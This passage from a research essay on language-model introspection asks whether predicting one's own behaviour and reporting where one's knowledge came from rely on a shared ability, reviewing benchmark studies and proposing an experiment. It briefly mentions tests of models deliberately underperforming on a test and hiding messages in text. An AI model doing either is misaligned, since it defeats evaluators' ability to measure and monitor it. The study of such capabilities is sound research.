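A model may need no self-knowledge to say that something came "from my training data", but some source reports do depend on the model's internal state. It is still unclear whether models produce those reports with the same ability they use to predict their own answers. Researchers can look for a shared ability by comparing models, training them, or examining their internal computation.

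If one ability limits performance on both tasks, models that predict their own behavior well should also report the sources of their knowledge well. A correlation across models wouldn't establish that the tasks share an ability, because a more capable model may do better at both for other reasons, such as following instructions more carefully. A lack of correlation would be evidence against a shared ability if the scores are reliable and the models differ enough.

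Researchers can also train a model on one task and test it on the other. If its source reports improve after training in self-prediction, the training has changed something that both tasks use. That could just be the model's tendency to answer questions about itself, so the experiment needs a comparison model trained on similar questions that don't require self-knowledge. If the source reports don't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because training may teach a narrow shortcut even when a broader ability exists.

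The most direct test is to disable the parts of the network that a model needs for one kind of report and see whether it also fails at the other. But both kinds also rely on the parts that read a prompt and write a reply. Failing at both is therefore weak evidence of a single underlying ability unless the model can still do an unrelated task, such as quoting a sentence from a document.

### Whether the same models do well at both

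Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models several self-knowledge tasks without any fine-tuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predict a particular word of one's answer, such as the second;
- predict which of two actions one would favor in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it;
- identify which of several similar questions produced a given response;
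- guess a secret word from clues that the same model wrote in another conversation.

Prompt reconstruction, the task of matching a response to its question, is the closest to a source report because the model has to identify the text that led to a response. But the model isn't looking back on an answer it has just given, and any reader can compare the response with the candidate questions.

On average, models did better on questions about themselves than other models did on the same questions (p = 0.021). This comparison pools all the tasks, so it doesn't show an advantage in prompt reconstruction specifically. It also averages the other models' scores, so a single very similar or very capable model might have matched the model's own score.

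The best models at predicting words were not the best at prompt reconstruction. Llama 3.3 70B led on words with 60.4 percent but scored 42.2 percent on prompt reconstruction, where Grok 4.1 Fast led with 60.7 percent. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came ninth of ten on words and third on prompt reconstruction. The published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the two tasks, which falls to 0.13 without Hermes 4 405B, the weakest model on both. With so few models, these figures are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

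The prompt-reconstruction scores are hard to interpret. The main text describes five candidate questions, but the prompt in the appendix lists three, so guessing would score either 20 or 33 percent. Nine of the ten models scored between 36 and 47 percent. The table also has an unexplained row called "Self Introspection". This row may give the models' average scores on questions about themselves, while the other rows average over several target models. If so, models had an advantage in predicting their own words and choices but were slightly worse than average at reconstructing their own prompts (39.1 percent against 43.4).

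Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine tasks, including both self-predictions and questions about influence. One task asks how often some feature would appear in the model's output. Another asks which of three parts of a prompt most affects the model's answer. The researchers subtract the score a model would get by following a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, so 0 means no useful self-knowledge and 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average, 0.147. The ranking of models changed from task to task and didn't simply follow their general capability.

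One of their examples shows how a bad self-prediction can produce a false report of influence. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a word problem about how many hours two people need to finish a puzzle, and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. In all five runs, Opus ignored this instruction and gave the correct answer, 1. When asked which part of the prompt had the most effect, it named the instruction, reasoning that it would have given a number below 1. Removing the instruction changed none of the answers, while removing the requirement to answer in hours changed all of them, mostly to 60, the number of minutes.

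Opus got the influence question wrong because it wrongly predicted it would obey the instruction. So the two kinds of report can be connected in a single response when the question is about what an answer depends on.

#### Reports of temperature

The temperature at which a model wrote a sentence, like the source of an answer, is a fact about how the text came about. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models then had to report whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked to write a factual sentence.

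The researchers then found that three judges did no better than guessing when asked whether a sentence had been written at a clearly low or clearly high temperature. The judges were the model that had just written the sentence, the same model in a new conversation, and a different model. The last two were shown the sentence and a description of the request.

This comparison separates two advantages that a model might have, neither of which helped here. Even in a new conversation, the model has the weights that produced the sentence, which self-simulation requires. It has the cache entries from writing the sentence only in the original conversation, and those entries might contain something like a source trace.

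GPT-4o had a clear advantage in predicting its own outputs, so an advantage on one task doesn't guarantee one on the other. But Binder and colleagues had fine-tuned their GPT-4o for self-prediction, while the temperature study used a slightly later version without that training. Temperature may also be unusually hard to report. Software applies it to the network's output scores when choosing each word, so the network never receives the setting. It would have to infer the temperature from the words, for example from the presence of one to which it had assigned a very low probability.

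### Whether training one improves the other

Binder and colleagues checked whether training in self-prediction improves other kinds of self-knowledge. They used the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the tasks without introspection.

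| Version of GPT-4o | Score on the whole dataset | Score on Predict Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Comparison training | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Self-prediction training | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Self-prediction training clearly helped with Predict Tokens, a task that closely resembles the training, but did not consistently improve performance on the other tasks. Binder and colleagues also found no clear gain in models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves, deliberately underperform on a test, or hide messages in text.

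The results are evidence against the simplest version of a shared ability, in which self-prediction training gives a model general access to its own workings. They are only indirect evidence about source reports, because the experiment didn't test whether the trained model was better at telling whether an answer came from a document or from training.

Other training has carried over to new subjects when the kind of question stayed the same. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which two models reported how heavily they weighed different attributes when making choices. The reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Fine-tuning on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 in new subject areas, and also improved reports of preferences the models had before this training. But the models were still reporting attribute weights,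 so the result doesn't show that they could now answer a different kind of question about themselves.

To test transfer between different kinds of question, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on one task at a time with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies among those it tries. This often improved its scores on the other tasks too, although the gains were uneven. Fine-tuning on examples of correct replies, with the same data, did not transfer reliably. Binder and colleagues used that kind of fine-tuning, which may partly explain why they found so little transfer.

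Transfer between these tasks doesn't show that the model gained access to its internal state, because what carries over may largely be general knowledge of how language models respond to prompts. When Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how often an edit to a prompt would change an answer, Qwen could do better than Llama even on questions about Llama. But in another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage on questions about themselves.

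Training a model to report one source of its answers doesn't always improve its reports about other sources. After training only on reports about users' suggestions, Qwen3-8B became worse at reporting the influence of search tools. If training doesn't carry over from one source to another, we have little reason to expect that training on a different task, such as predicting its own behavior, will improve a model's source reports.

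### Whether both use the same computation

No experiment has compared the computation behind self-prediction with the computation behind source reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) developed a method that could make this comparison. They studied whether models use the same weights to make decisions and to describe how they make them.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For example, a model might choose one of two washing machines for Gregor Samsa, based on their noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had five hidden weights, which the researchers drew at random so that the models couldn't guess them from common sense. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights, which they had not trained them to do.

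The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose according to the hidden weights well before it could accurately describe how it was choosing. After 1,000 training steps, the weights inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

To find where the model stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuned changes from groups of layers. The layers where this affected choices and reports were five or six layers earlier in the version with accurate reports than in the other version. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in layers early enough for its existing mechanisms to put it into words. A further experiment supports this, because fine-tuning only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model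 produced much more accurate reports than fine-tuning all 40.

Removing layers shows roughly where the information is, but choices and reports could still depend on different weights in the same layers. The researchers therefore trained 32 pairs of models, each on a single new character. The two models in a pair made similar choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

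To test for a causal link, researchers switched on only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect. This is good evidence that, in these models, accurate reports depend partly on the same weights as the decisions they describe.

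The method distinguishes groups of models better than individual models, because the similarity scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues also caution that a low score is not strong evidence that a report is inaccurate. Their models reported preferences, which are tendencies, but did not report where those preferences came from.

Other kinds of self-report may share more of their mechanisms. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that components a model uses to detect disturbances in its activations also help it report ordinary internal signals. This makes it more plausible that several kinds of self-report share a mechanism, but the study did not include reports of where a model's knowledge came from.

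Finding the same information in a model's activations during both tasks would not show that one ability underlies both. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Before OLMo 3 32B was trained, when its weights were random, a probe identified the sentence 37.2 percent of the time. Early in pre-training, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1 percent. By the end of pre-training, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. A model's activations may therefore contain information that could support both kinds of report long before the model can use it for either.

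### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study appears to have trained a model and an outside model on the first model's behavior and then tested both on the sources of its answers. Such an experiment could combine the methods described above:

1. Fine-tune model A to predict properties of its own answers. Fine-tune model B on the same examples, so that it learns to predict A. Leave out all questions about sources.
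2. Fine-tune a close relative of A on these examples too, to test whether any advantage comes from similarity.
3. Ask all three models to predict A's answers to new prompts.
4. Have A answer factual questions with a document in the context. Then show all three models the same conversation and ask where A's answer came from.
5. Repeat the source questions with a copy of A that has had no extra training and with one that has had comparison training like that of Binder and colleagues.

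When a model's description of itself is compared with an observer's, both must have access to the same text, because an apparent advantage can come from having more information. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models wrote descriptions of themselves and of other models. When both kinds of description were based on the same 90 recorded choices and the same prompt, self-descriptions scored 0.781 for accuracy and observers' descriptions scored 0.771, a difference well within the uncertainty.

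The researchers should score the reports against the actual source, not against what A reports. Otherwise B could succeed by learning that A usually replies "context", even when that reply is wrong.

#### Cases in which the text doesn't reveal the source

For the dependence standard, the test should use only answers that match the document, half of which A would also give without it. The researchers should include questions that A can answer without the document but B can't, and questions that B can answer without it but A can't, so that a question's general difficulty doesn't reveal whether A needed the document.

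These cases can't show which source A used when it could have either recalled the fact or copied it from the document. To test that under the process standard, the researchers would have to control which source A uses. They could block A's attention to the document while it answers in a random half of the cases, so that it has to recall the fact. In the other half, they would have to suppress recall so that it has to copy.

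As with the randomly assigned aliases, an outside model could then only guess. A would need to keep the cache it built while answering, because rereading the conversation would produce new entries without the effects of the intervention. The main weakness is that A might detect the intervention itself rather than whether it copied or recalled the answer.

#### What the results would mean

| Predicting A's behavior | Reporting the source of A's answers | Likely explanation |
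|---|---|---|
| A does better than B | A does better than B | The tasks may share an ability |
| A does better than B | A and B do equally well | A's advantage in self-prediction doesn't extend to sources |
| A and B do equally well | A does better than B | Source reports use other information, such as a source trace |
| A and B do equally well | A and B do equally well | The text and the examples of A's behavior are enough for both tasks |

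If A does better than B on both tasks, it might still have two separate abilities. The copies of A in step 5 help to show whether it has one ability or two. If self-prediction training improves A's source reports more than comparison training does, a shared ability is the better explanation. If A reports sources equally well without self-prediction training, its advantage in reporting sources probably has another basis. If self-prediction training improves source reports only under the dependence standard, that would suggest that self-prediction helps with questions about influence but not about process.

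Comparing A with its close relative tests whether only A has access to the information needed for both tasks. If the relative does as well as A on both, having similar weights is enough to do them. Researchers could then disable the components of A that matter most for self-prediction. If A also becomes unable to report its sources but can still quote the document, the two tasks probably share more than a general ability to read and answer questions.

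#### How many cases it would need

The difference between A and B may be small. For two models with an accuracy near *p*, the approximate number of independent cases that each model needs is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where *d* is the difference to be detected. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a gap of 3 percentage points near 75 percent accuracy, *n* is about 3,300. Several questions about the same fact or document would not count as independent cases.

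The experiment might need fewer cases because A and B answer the same questions. If exactly one of them is right in 20 percent of cases, about 1,700 cases would be enough. But showing that A's advantage is 3 points larger on one task than on the other takes about twice as many cases per task as detecting a 3-point advantage on one task. Introspect-Bench has about 200 cases per task, so by the formula above it could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points.
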